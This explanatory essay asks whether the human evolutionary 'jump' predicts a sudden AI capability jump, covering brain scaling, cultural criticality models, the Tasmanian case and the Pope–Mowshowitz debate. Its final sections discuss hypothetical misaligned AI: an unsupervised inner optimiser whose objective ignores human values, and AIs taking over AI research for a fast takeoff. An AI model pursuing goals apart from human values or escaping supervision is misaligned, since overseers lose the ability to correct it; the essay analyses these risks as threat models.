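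Some neuroscientists think the human brain's proportions depart from the primate pattern. According to *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, the human neocortex is 35% larger than expected for a primate with a brain that size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up 28.5% of the neocortex in humans and 11.3% in macaques. One region at the very front of the prefrontal cortex takes up twice as large a share of the brain in humans as in chimpanzees.

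The prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in macaques, but this does not prove a new design, because the share also rises with brain size among other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old estimates of about 10% for small primates, 17% for chimpanzees and nearly 30% for humans, and treats the human neocortex as following the usual scaling rule. In 2016, Gabi and colleagues compared neuron counts instead of volumes and found no relative expansion of the human prefrontal region, as Neuroscience News reported. Critics say that researchers doing this kind of work measure a stand-in for the prefrontal cortex, such as everything in front of the brain's movement areas, because scans do not show its true border.

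Even if the proportions of the human brain are exactly what scaling predicts, humans have much more prefrontal cortex than chimpanzees in absolute terms, and this may allow new abilities. *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) describes how hard it is to tell which features of the human brain are by-products of its size and which are specialisations for language or for understanding other minds.

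Nobody has found a brain part or cell type unique to humans that would explain the jump. Large spindle-shaped neurons once looked promising. In 2005, *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* described them as unique to apes and humans, and much more numerous in humans, but researchers later reported them in whales and elephants too. A March 2026 review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, notes that primates share almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice. This supports Cannell's claim that a mouse brain already has the main components of a human brain. But the review also stresses that species differ substantially in other ways, and a list of shared parts doesn't show how those parts are connected.

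### Toddlers and apes

If a new design had made humans better at thinking in general, we might expect human children to outperform apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger to find food.

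On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The researchers concluded that humans develop a talent for learning from one another early in life, which gives them access to their culture's knowledge.

The result is some evidence against the architecture premise, but it can be read in other ways. The experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for children. The children had also spent two and a half years among talking adults, so part of their lead may be cultural. And they were toddlers, while many of the apes were years older. If an improvement in general reasoning appears only later in childhood, the test would have missed it.

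Horner and Whiten found a more specific difference in 2005. They showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some actions that did nothing. The chimpanzees copied the useless actions when the box was opaque, but tended to skip them when it was transparent and they could see that the actions were pointless. The children generally copied everything in both cases. This made them less efficient with the box, but copying everything is useful when learning to prepare a poisonous root, since a cook may not know which of the traditional steps removes the poison.

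Cannell argues that a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. If so, human abilities depend on culture, but culture alone is not enough. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke, and the boy began to imitate her food calls. Some inherited difference must explain why a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not develop human abilities such as algebra. It is still unclear whether that difference is a new kind of brain, or a bigger one with a stronger inclination to talk and copy.

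### Which genes changed?

Several genetic changes found only in humans affect how much the cortex grows. In 2015, Florio and colleagues described *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that arose by partial duplication after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. It increases the number of stem cells that produce cortical neurons. When Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets in 2020, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) argues that extra copies of DUF1220, a stretch of protein that human genes encode many times, drove the growth of primate brains in general and the human brain in particular.

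In a 2025 study, Liu and colleagues gave mice the human version of *HARE5*, a piece of DNA that controls how active a neighbouring gene is. The mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons.

Such findings are evidence that genes mattered, but these genes mostly produce more cortex, which is what Cannell's account requires. Evidence for a new design would have to come from genes that alter how neurons connect, learn or communicate, and there is less of it. In 2013, Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitor cells into newborn mice. Glia are the brain's supporting cells, and the human ones largely replaced the mice's own. The mice then learned several tasks faster. When another writer pointed this out to Cannell, he replied that he would not have predicted it, though he suspected that the faster learning used more energy.

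Tajima and colleagues (2025) studied *NOVA1*, a gene active in neurons. The human version of its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. Mice with the human version made different calls from ordinary mice, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females. This links a recent human mutation to vocal communication, but it doesn't show that the mutation contributed to language.

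Fossils show that brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over about three million years, from around 450 cubic centimetres in early australopiths to about 1,350 in people today. Püschel and colleagues (2024) found that most of this growth happened gradually within species, not in leaps between species. A skull preserves a brain's size and some of its outline but very little of its wiring, so a sudden change in design could have left no trace in the fossils.

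### Why the causes are hard to separate

Genes and culture evolved together, so a trait that distinguishes humans today may be a result of the jump rather than its cause. The standard example is the ability to digest milk. Most mammals lose it after infancy, but many people descended from herders have a mutation that lets them keep it for life. Herding came first and gave people with the mutation an advantage. Someone who looked only at the genes might conclude that the mutation had caused people to keep cows.

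The same could be true of the brain. It makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, as Herculano-Houzel (2012) notes in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*. She and her colleagues have suggested that human ancestors escaped the limit that diet places on other apes' brains. One possible explanation is cooking, which releases more energy from food. But people learn to cook from each other. A somewhat larger brain might have made cooking easier to learn, and cooked food might then have supported a still larger brain. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (2022) similarly describes human brain evolution as a set of cycles that reinforce one another, some within a lifetime and others across generations.

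In such a loop, the jump needs both the brain and culture, much as audio feedback needs both a microphone and a loudspeaker. Researchers can still ask which change started the loop, and dates help a little. *ARHGAP11B* probably arose about five million years ago, far too early to explain by itself why technology took off when it did. The human form of *NOVA1* spread much later, after the split from Neanderthals, but by then people's ancestors had been making tools for well over two million years, and the mutation may have spread because communication was already valuable.

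### What the premise would mean for AI

The architecture premise, as stated above, is probably false. The human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, researchers have found no uniquely human component that would account for the jump, and toddlers match chimpanzees on physical problems while far surpassing them on social ones. But Gua's case suggests that culture alone could not have produced the difference. The best-supported explanation is that humans evolved larger brains and inherited changes in how readily they communicate and copy, and that culture accounts for much of the remaining difference. It is still possible that a small change in wiring made brains better at reasoning in general, since neither fossils nor neuron counts would reveal it.

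If the premise were true, AI progress could come with little warning. Existing systems would lack the crucial design, and enlarging them would improve them only gradually until somebody found that design. One of Cannell's opponents argued that the jump would be sharper than the human one, because early humans had to accumulate their culture over thousands of years, whereas an AI with the new design could start with everything people have written. Cannell replied that the main ingredients of a general learner have been known for decades, and that what remains to be invented will mostly make systems more efficient.

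A new architecture could still produce a jump in AI, even if none did in human prehistory, because AI developers can try designs that natural selection never reached. Scaling is not necessarily slow or safe either. Even if intelligence comes mainly from the amount of computation, as Cannell believes, an AI's hardware does not have to fit inside a skull. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

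## What is cultural criticality?

Many animals have some culture. Chimpanzees in different forests use different tools, and young songbirds learn the local song from their elders. If culture accounts for much of the gap between humans and other apes, there must be some reason why it developed so far in only one lineage. One proposed reason is that culture has a threshold above which a group's knowledge keeps growing instead of levelling off.

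Cannell calls this threshold *cultural criticality*. He defined it in a comment on Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), which disputes Pope's account of human evolution. Cannell wrote that civilisation could emerge only once people transmitted enough new information about the world "to overcome the dissipative loss of death", meaning the knowledge lost when people die. He thinks only symbolic language could carry that much general knowledge. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he calls the human case a "runaway recursive criticality".

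Cannell also describes the change as an increase in the data available to each learner. Below the threshold, an animal can learn from roughly one lifetime of experience, while above it a person can learn from the experience of everyone in their society over many generations. For a thousand people and a hundred generations, that could be up to 100,000 lifetimes, although most of those people will have learned much the same things.

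The idea that culture made humans exceptional has wide support outside the AI debate. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, review a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that humans dominate other species because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individual humans are so clever. They are sympathetic to this view. The claim that there is a sharp threshold needs separate evidence.

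### The comparison with a chain reaction

Physicists use "criticality" for the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of these escape from the material or end up in nuclei that do not split, while others split further nuclei and release more neutrons. The course of the reaction depends on the average number of new splittings each splitting causes. If it is 0.99, a thousand splittings lead to 990, then 980, and the reaction dies away. If it is 1.01, a thousand lead to 1,010, then 1,020, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

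In the comparison, a neutron that escapes is like knowledge that dies with its owner. Neutrons escape more easily from a small lump of uranium because a larger share of them start near the surface, so a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Similarly, in a small group, only three people may know a skill, and it can be lost if they all die in one bad winter.

Unlike neutrons, which are interchangeable, some pieces of knowledge make others easier to keep or discover. Culture can therefore raise its own rate of growth. For example, a society that invents writing will lose less of what it learns afterwards.

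### A toy model

A simple model shows how a threshold can arise from gradual changes. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $K(t)$ be the amount of knowledge in a population in generation $t$:

$$K(t+1) = (r+g)\,K(t) + i$$

Here $r$ is the share of existing knowledge that the next generation retains, $g$ is the new knowledge people derive from each unit of old knowledge, and $i$ is what they invent from nothing. Let $i$ be 10 and $r$ be 0.95, so that each generation loses 5% of what the previous one knew.

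If $g$ is 0.04, then $r+g$ is 0.99, and knowledge shrinks by 1% a generation apart from the 10 new units. It stops growing when 1% of it equals 10 units, which happens at 1,000. In general, the ceiling is

$$K^{*} = \frac{i}{1-r-g}$$

If $g$ is 0.06, then $r+g$ is 1.01 and there is no ceiling. Growth settles towards 1% a generation and continues without limit. Starting from nothing, the two populations develop as follows:

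| Generations | Knowledge if $g$ = 0.04 | Knowledge if $g$ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 105 |
| 100 | 634 | 1,705 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 21 million |

A small, smooth change in $g$ makes an enormous difference, but only after a long time. An observer who watched both populations for ten generations would hardly notice that one was above the threshold. At 1% growth per generation, knowledge takes about 70 generations to double, or roughly 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Crossing such a threshold leads to a sudden take-off only if $r+g$ goes well above one or continues to rise.

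Inventing more things from nothing does not help a population cross the critical threshold. Doubling $i$ doubles the ceiling to 2,000 but does not remove it. Greater individual intelligence would matter more if it also helped people understand their teachers, which would raise $r$, or build on what they had learned, which would raise $g$.

In real populations, $r$ and $g$ vary. Writing and teaching raise $r$. But a lifetime is too short to learn an unlimited amount, so $r$ would eventually fall as knowledge accumulated, unless people specialised or stored knowledge outside their heads.

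### How faithful must copying be?

In research on cultural evolution, *transmission fidelity* is how well social learning preserves information. In the toy model, higher fidelity means a higher $r$. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled a group whose members could invent new traits, modify old ones, combine two traits into a third, or lose traits through poor copying. Small improvements in fidelity were enough to start cumulative culture, without any change in brain architecture. Modifying and combining traits mattered less, and inventing new ones hardly mattered. Similarly, $i$ cannot move the toy population past its threshold.

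Poor copying limits how much culture a population can accumulate, because learners have to spend time and effort reconstructing whatever their teachers failed to convey. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* gives open-heart surgery as an example of a skill that nobody could reliably pick up casually from others.

The threshold may be very high. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) simulated how brains and social learning evolve together. Fidelity had to exceed 85% before large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, even in populations that already learned from one another. In populations that began mostly with solitary learners, which the researchers consider more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 100%. They acknowledge that they set up the simulation to make social learning difficult, so these percentages may be too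 high for real animals.

The same work gives one reason a species might stay below the threshold even if it would be better off above it. A brain that can absorb a lot of culture uses energy from the start, but its benefits outweigh that energy use only when there is already a lot of culture to absorb. Biologists call this a *fitness valley* because the intermediate steps are worse than either end. A commenter on Kulveit's essay makes the same point by calling cultural evolution a catch-22. The more a species already relies on social learning, the shallower the valley.

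Human copying has become more faithful over time, partly through culture. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language and shared attention among the early improvements, and teaching and simpler step-by-step methods among the later ones. But people do not copy everything carefully, so a single number for human copying fidelity is a simplification. According to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, preschool children copy more exactly when an adult describes the actions as the way people do things than when the adult presents them as a means to an end.

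### Tasmania

The best-known mathematical model of cultural loss concerns population size. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the isolated Tasmanians then lost skills their ancestors had. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

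In Henrich's model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. They typically fall short by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Their results also vary, by an amount $\beta$, and through luck or experiment a few learners surpass the person they copied. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

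where $\varepsilon$ is a constant, about 0.577. The formula has a simple interpretation. The best of $N$ people is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the mean, so copying that person pulls everyone up by this much. Imperfect copying then pulls them down by $\alpha$, apart from a small correction of $\beta\varepsilon$ because the occasional lucky results raise the average. Skill improves if the population is larger than a critical size:

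$$N^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

As made-up values, let $\beta$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 8 for making a barbed bone spear point and 6 for making a simple club. The spear point then needs about 1,670 learners and the club only about 230. Henrich estimates that roughly 800 of Tasmania's 4,000 or so people were effective learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and one sex. With 800 learners, clubs would keep improving while spear points got worse. This matches one Tasmanian pattern that might otherwise seem odd, in which stone tools improved somewhat while bone tools disappeared.

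Henrich considered another explanation, that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. He compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate, hunted similar animals, and kept bows, nets, sewn clothing and barbed spears. Making their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegian population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and it stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact with outsiders.

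### The dispute over population size

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) criticises both this model's assumptions and its fit with the evidence. Its most damaging objection is that everyone in the model copies the most skilled person. If people instead copy the most common behaviour, or learn only from a parent, population size has no effect on skill. If they copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Several studies of small societies have found that children learn mainly from their parents.

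Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. He added learning from parents to his model and found that the critical size stayed the same as long as people sometimes copied the best person. Parental learning only slowed the change. But this version effectively assumes that children copy their parents without loss, and it still requires some learners to find and copy the best person. Vaesen and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that people learn from a parent and then from someone chosen at random.

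They also dispute Henrich's assumption that people will turn to simpler tools when their skill declines. If a disease kills some of a village's best net fishers, the others might instead practise more, trade for food or accept a smaller catch, since the village now has fewer people to feed.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the models and ignored much of the evidence. The studies Henrich's group cites include a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and others, in which larger groups were better at preserving complex designs in a computer game, and research on invention in cities and on how quickly languages change. Vaesen and colleagues were unpersuaded and responded with *Reply to Henrich et al.: The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*.

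Laboratory experiments support the general mechanism better than the Tasmanian case does. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, describes studies in which chains of people made paper aeroplanes, baskets or stone tools, each person learning from those before them. Their products were more likely to improve when participants could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected. Designs could improve without people understanding why they worked, as long as people copied the successful ones. But the chains are short and the participants have already spent their lives learning from their own cultures, so the experiments cannot show how culture first took off.

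A large population would not be enough if its members could learn little. Fogarty (2017) modelled populations whose members had limited learning capacity, and found that low capacity reduced both the rate of cultural evolution and the number of traits a population eventually had, compared with earlier predictions. This fits the evidence about brains in the previous section. It also means cultural criticality could be real even if Henrich's explanation of Tasmania fails, since a threshold might depend mainly on fidelity or on learning capacity.

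### Stone tools

If humans crossed a threshold, the archaeological record should contain a trace of it. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. For comparison, they counted the steps needed for tools made by other primates, inexperienced people and random flaking, which took between one and six.

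Until about 1.8 million years ago, ancient tools stayed within that range. Between then and about 600,000 years ago, tools took four to seven steps to make, only slightly more than the comparison tools. The number of steps then rose quickly, to between five and 18. Paige and Perreault take this as a sign that toolmakers had begun to depend on knowledge accumulated over generations.

The rise began about 300,000 years before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, so it probably involved ancestors that humans share with Neanderthals. It gives only a minimum age for cumulative culture, because earlier people may have accumulated knowledge about plants, hunting or woodworking that left no trace. It also does not establish when Cannell's threshold was crossed, because in the toy model even a population with a ceiling on its knowledge ends up with far more than its members invent in one generation.

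The later record is compatible with a slow start. Commenters on Kulveit's essay disagree about when the decisive change occurred. One dates it to the origin of *Homo sapiens* and says that Neanderthal stone tools did not advance in half a million years. That claim about Neanderthals is too strong, since they learned to make glue from birch bark. Another commenter thinks early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other hominins and considers the start of farming, about 12,000 years ago, a better candidate for a sharp turn. Both patterns could occur in a population that had already crossed a threshold but was still growing slowly.

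### Other animals build on what they learn

Recent experiments have weakened the claim that only humans have cumulative culture. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a puzzle box in which they had to push one tab aside before they could push a second and reach sugar. No bee worked this out alone, even in colonies given the box for up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by adding a temporary reward for moving the first tab. Other bees then learned the whole sequence from the trained ones, without that extra reward.

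Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. At a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees had three months to discover that they could get peanuts by holding a drawer open and putting a wooden ball into it. None succeeded. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

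Both experiments show that animals can learn from others something they did not discover themselves, which is one requirement of cumulative culture. But humans supplied the innovation in both cases, so the experiments are better evidence of how well bees and chimpanzees retain knowledge than of how often they add to it.

When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair of homing pigeons with an inexperienced bird, later pairs flew more direct routes. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced such improvements with simple simulated navigators that could not think and had no sophisticated communication. In an earlier study, *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, researchers passed touchscreen patterns along chains of baboons, and the patterns became more structured and easier to reproduce.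 Some accumulation may therefore result from social transmission itself, without special mental abilities.

But a pigeon's route can't get shorter than a straight line. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) argue that many animals accumulate cultural improvements but eventually stop, while humans can keep extending their culture into new areas. They attribute this open-endedness to people's ability to represent and communicate long sequences of instructions with goals nested inside other goals.

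The same distinction appears in the toy model. Suppose a species retains half of its knowledge each generation and adds only 10 new units. Its knowledge accumulates but levels off at 20 units, so the species is far below the threshold. Evidence of cumulative culture in bees, pigeons and chimpanzees is therefore compatible with cultural criticality, if the threshold concerns open-ended growth. Such evidence would count against Cannell's theory only if it showed that another species had culture that kept growing.

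### Kulveit's rival account

Kulveit accepts that culture was important but doubts that humans took off because they became able to pass on what they learned. Pope claims that other animals pass on information only through their genes, which Kulveit calls something between speculative and wrong.

Animals already had many other channels. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, and mothers pass on microbes and hormonal signals. Chemical marks can change how active inherited genes are. Beavers leave behind dams that shape the lives of later beavers. Kulveit argues that such channels have evolved repeatedly because they are so useful. It would be surprising if a species could still have gained an enormous benefit merely by widening them.

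Kulveit's main example is the mirror neuron, which fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey brain do this. He infers that monkeys could copy a great deal of behaviour from their parents, and that if they copy little, the reason must be something other than a lack of capacity. This inference is the weakest part of his case, because macaques, in which researchers discovered these neurons, are poor imitators. A neuron that responds to a familiar action also does not necessarily help an animal learn an unfamiliar one.

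The other channels also carry much less than speech does. Chemical marks on genes can adjust an animal's development, but they can't carry instructions for building a boat. In the comments on Kulveit's essay, Pope replies that the older channels are already full. They give each generation a fixed head start over one that had only genes. Human culture lets the head start grow, because the much faster learning of brains can add to the total in every generation. Kulveit answers that animals may leave their channels partly unused because learning more would not be worth it. If so, some event could have made learning more valuable before greater capacity evolved.

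He proposes that this event was the start of culture as an evolutionary process in its own right. A *cultural replicator* is anything that spreads by being copied from brain to brain, such as a word, a ritual or a way of making fire. Its reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of people who acquire it from each person who has it, as epidemiologists use $R$ for the number of people each patient infects. A replicator dies out if $R$ is below one and spreads until it runs out of people to reach if $R$ is above one. Once replicators could spread this way, variants could compete, and a second evolutionary search began alongside the genetic one.

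Kulveit describes culture as a search that runs on many brains at once and continues after they die. It is faster than genetic evolution and could find advantages that genes had not, including fire, symbolic communication, specialisation and trade. On this account, the main change is that culture also spreads ideas between people of the same generation and tests those ideas against one another, which is missed by asking only how many bits parents pass to their children.

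Kulveit's threshold concerns a single item of culture, whose $R$ must exceed one, while Cannell's concerns a population's whole stock of knowledge. A catchy song can have an $R$ above one without making anyone more capable. But if useful skills began to spread through whole groups, fewer of them would vanish when one person died, and each generation would retain a larger share of the previous one's knowledge. Passing Kulveit's threshold might therefore have pushed a population over Cannell's.

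### The 128-bit spell

To show why the difference matters, Kulveit imagines a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that increases fitness by 50%. These bits are the first cultural replicator. They are equivalent to about 16 characters of typed text, so any species that can copy a short sequence of actions or sounds can transmit them, but the ancestors don't have the right string.

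In this story, the jump can be much more sudden than it would be if copying gradually improved. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings of that length, and a string with one wrong bit does nothing, so natural selection cannot favor a group for getting closer. A group might be able to copy the spell perfectly for a million years, with no sign of what was coming, before someone happens on the right string. If the spell passes only from parents to children and its users leave 50% more offspring, it can go from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations, or less than 600 years. It spreads faster if people also learn it from friends.

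In the toy model, $r+g$ rose smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, so growth above the threshold began slowly. A discovery like the spell could raise the sum from well below one to well above it in a single step. The size of the jump would depend on what the discovery made possible, and the earlier trend in copying would not show that a jump was coming.

Kulveit does not claim that the real event was like this, and no known human invention is so arbitrary. Language probably had useful intermediate stages, since a few words are better than none. But he thinks language resembles a piece of code more than an increase in the quantity of data. He compares it to attaching modems to an old telephone line, which suddenly lets the same wires carry far more. Cannell's own emphasis on symbolic language gives Kulveit some support, because a learner might acquire a better code abruptly even if its capacity to copy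 had grown slowly.

Kulveit also points out that apes can learn signs from humans, which he takes to mean that their brains could use a language they never invented. The apes learned many signs, but researchers have disputed whether they ever combined them into sentences. An ape that learned signs but no grammar would lack most of what makes language open-ended, so the example does not rule out an inherited difference between apes and humans.

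Farming seems unlikely to have been delayed by the lack of a chance discovery. People in several separate regions took it up within a few thousand years of one another, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. So many groups would probably not have found one improbable idea at nearly the same time. A shared cause, such as a milder climate or an earlier build-up of knowledge, better explains the timing. This does not rule out a lucky discovery much earlier, before people spread out of Africa.

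Pope answered that his argument requires only that other species were wasting a large amount of learning and that humans could not have taken off without a way to recover it. Better transmission need not have been the only cause of the human take-off. Kulveit objected that as the claim becomes more general, it becomes harder to refute but less informative about AI, the subject Pope wants to apply it to.

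Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is gone. Many traits of living people may, like milk digestion, be results of the jump, and Kulveit estimates that culture has been shaping human genes for about ten thousand generations. He compares ignoring this to explaining chihuahuas by supposing that their wolf ancestors had an untapped reserve of loyalty and harmlessness. Stone tools show some of the steps in toolmaking, but they don't show whether people learned those steps because imitation gradually improved or because they had the first words to describe them.

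## Does the human jump predict a similar jump in AI?

Nobody knows exactly how culture took off, but Pope's forecast for AI depends on only one part of the explanation, which is that what animals learned was lost when they died, until culture began to preserve it.

### A billion steps for every one

Natural selection takes one step per generation, when animals with some genes leave more offspring than animals with others. In the same period, each animal's brain makes an enormous number of small adjustments in response to experience. These adjustments are lost when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again with genes that have hardly changed.

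To reproduce this, Pope writes, an AI developer would have to train a network from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the code and begin again. Progress would speed up abruptly once each network could pass some of its knowledge to the next, even if the networks were no better at learning. Pope thinks this is what happened to humans.

To estimate the size of the effect, he assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture for good:

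$$2 \times 630{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 126{,}000$$

Natural selection makes one update in that time, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

This calculation treats all updates as equal. A brain update might store only where someone left a knife, while one step of natural selection acts on every varying gene in a population at once. Pope thinks a brain update probably stores more than an evolutionary one, which would make his figure too low, but he has no measurement of either. The one part in 10,000 is also an assumption.

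Taken literally, the calculation implies that other apes should have had a jump too. Culture keeps pace with genes if just one update in 1.26 billion reaches the next generation. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother must receive far more than that, yet chimpanzee culture never took off. Pope's reply to Kulveit addresses this, because if culture can pass on only a fixed amount, every generation gets the same head start. But then the explanation depends on the threshold for open-ended growth. The figure of 100,000 indicates at most how fast culture can advance beyond that threshold, not how abruptly a species crosses it.

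A commenter on Pope's essay imagined a species that could magically pass everything a parent knew to its young. The commenter guessed that meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge would still live like meerkats, only perhaps 30% better. If so, most of the knowledge meerkats lose at death is of little use, and saving it would cause a jump only in a species whose brains could use it. The case of Gua, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, supports the same conclusion.

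### Is there similar waste in AI training?

Researchers have tried training methods that have two levels, as evolution does. In neural architecture search, an outer program tries many network designs and trains each one to see how well it performs. Pope argues that this is a poor use of computing power, and that a developer gets more from training one large model. Developers can first use small models to help choose the settings. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all of GPT-4's preliminary tuning used as much computation as the final training run.

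He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that computation.

Companies do throw away some work, because they usually train each new model from scratch. But each leading model has used several times as much computation as the one before. If every model uses $k$ times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used this fraction of the newest one's computation:

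$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{1}{k^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{k-1}$$

For $k = 10$ the fraction is about 11%, so a company that could reuse all its past computation would increase its effective budget by only about 11%. Even for $k = 2$, its effective budget would only double, which is far short of a factor of 100,000.

This is the best-supported part of Pope's argument, but it covers only the computation used in training. An AI may also work something out after training and lose it when the conversation ends.

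### What a repeat of the human case would take

Pope lists three conditions for an AI to take a sharp left turn for the same reasons as humans. A developer would have to:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser whose own loss function makes no mention of human values. The human counterpart is the brain, whose systems of reward and prediction make no mention of inclusive genetic fitness.
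2. Give this inner optimiser billions of times more optimisation power (roughly, the amount of searching and learning it does) than the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision. Natural selection does not step in when a person fails to learn behaviour that would spread their genes.

Pope compares this to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers also have to prevent fires, in fuel tanks for example, but the clowns' crash records would not help them.

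In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Pope's conditions. He wrote the response after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Mowshowitz argued that an inner optimiser would be just as dangerous if a developer created it by accident. He also saw no reason it would need a billionfold advantage, since it might only have to be better than the outer optimiser at the tasks that matter. He added that supervision could be present but too weak to work.

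Pope answered that his list describes only sharp left turns with the same cause as the human one. This is a fair reply, but it makes the list less reassuring, because a developer who avoids all three conditions rules out only that cause, and an AI could still take a sharp left turn for another reason.

### Two other routes to a fast takeoff

Pope himself thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AIs take over AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He doubts that AIs could get very far by reworking the data they already have, since scientific theories also stall without new observations.

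He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of humans, because neither would suddenly release a learner several orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also thinks researchers could experiment on weaker versions first. He expects the gains to be narrower, because an AI would need new data for each new field.

Mowshowitz thinks these routes closely resemble the human one. He compares AIs that improve AI research to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that seek out training data to adults preparing lessons for children. In Pope's own account, humans became powerful by doing such things.

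Mowshowitz also expects the result to be abrupt. Many copies of an AI as good as a human researcher, all working at computer speed, might accelerate research by orders of magnitude. He points out that each stage of history has been shorter than the last, with millennia of farming, centuries of industry and decades of computing. A takeoff lasting a few years, which he calls "a sharp enough left turn", would continue the pattern.

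In reply, Pope grants that the human jump moderately resembles the data route, but he sees little resemblance to AI research because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains. He adds that a fast takeoff is a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails.

How abrupt the research route would be depends on how much research time is spent thinking rather than running experiments. A commenter on Pope's essay gave the example of a person who takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour and has a 75% chance. Counting only design time, the AI has about 250 times as many successes per day. But if the experiment is a training run that lasts three weeks, each attempt takes the person 28 days and the AI about 21, so the AI has only about twice as many. The example favours Pope, but it assumes that the AI runs one experiment at a time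 and cannot learn the same thing from a shorter one.

### How much evidence is one case?

Mowshowitz uses an imaginary history to make a more general objection. Suppose civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone who learned this, he says, would become less worried about a sharp left turn in AI. If that is right, what actually happened must be some reason to worry more.

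Pope's answer uses probabilities. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to jump in capability, and $J$ the observation that humans did. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $G$ after observing $J$:

$$P(G \mid J) = \frac{P(J \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(J \mid G)\,P(G) + P(J \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

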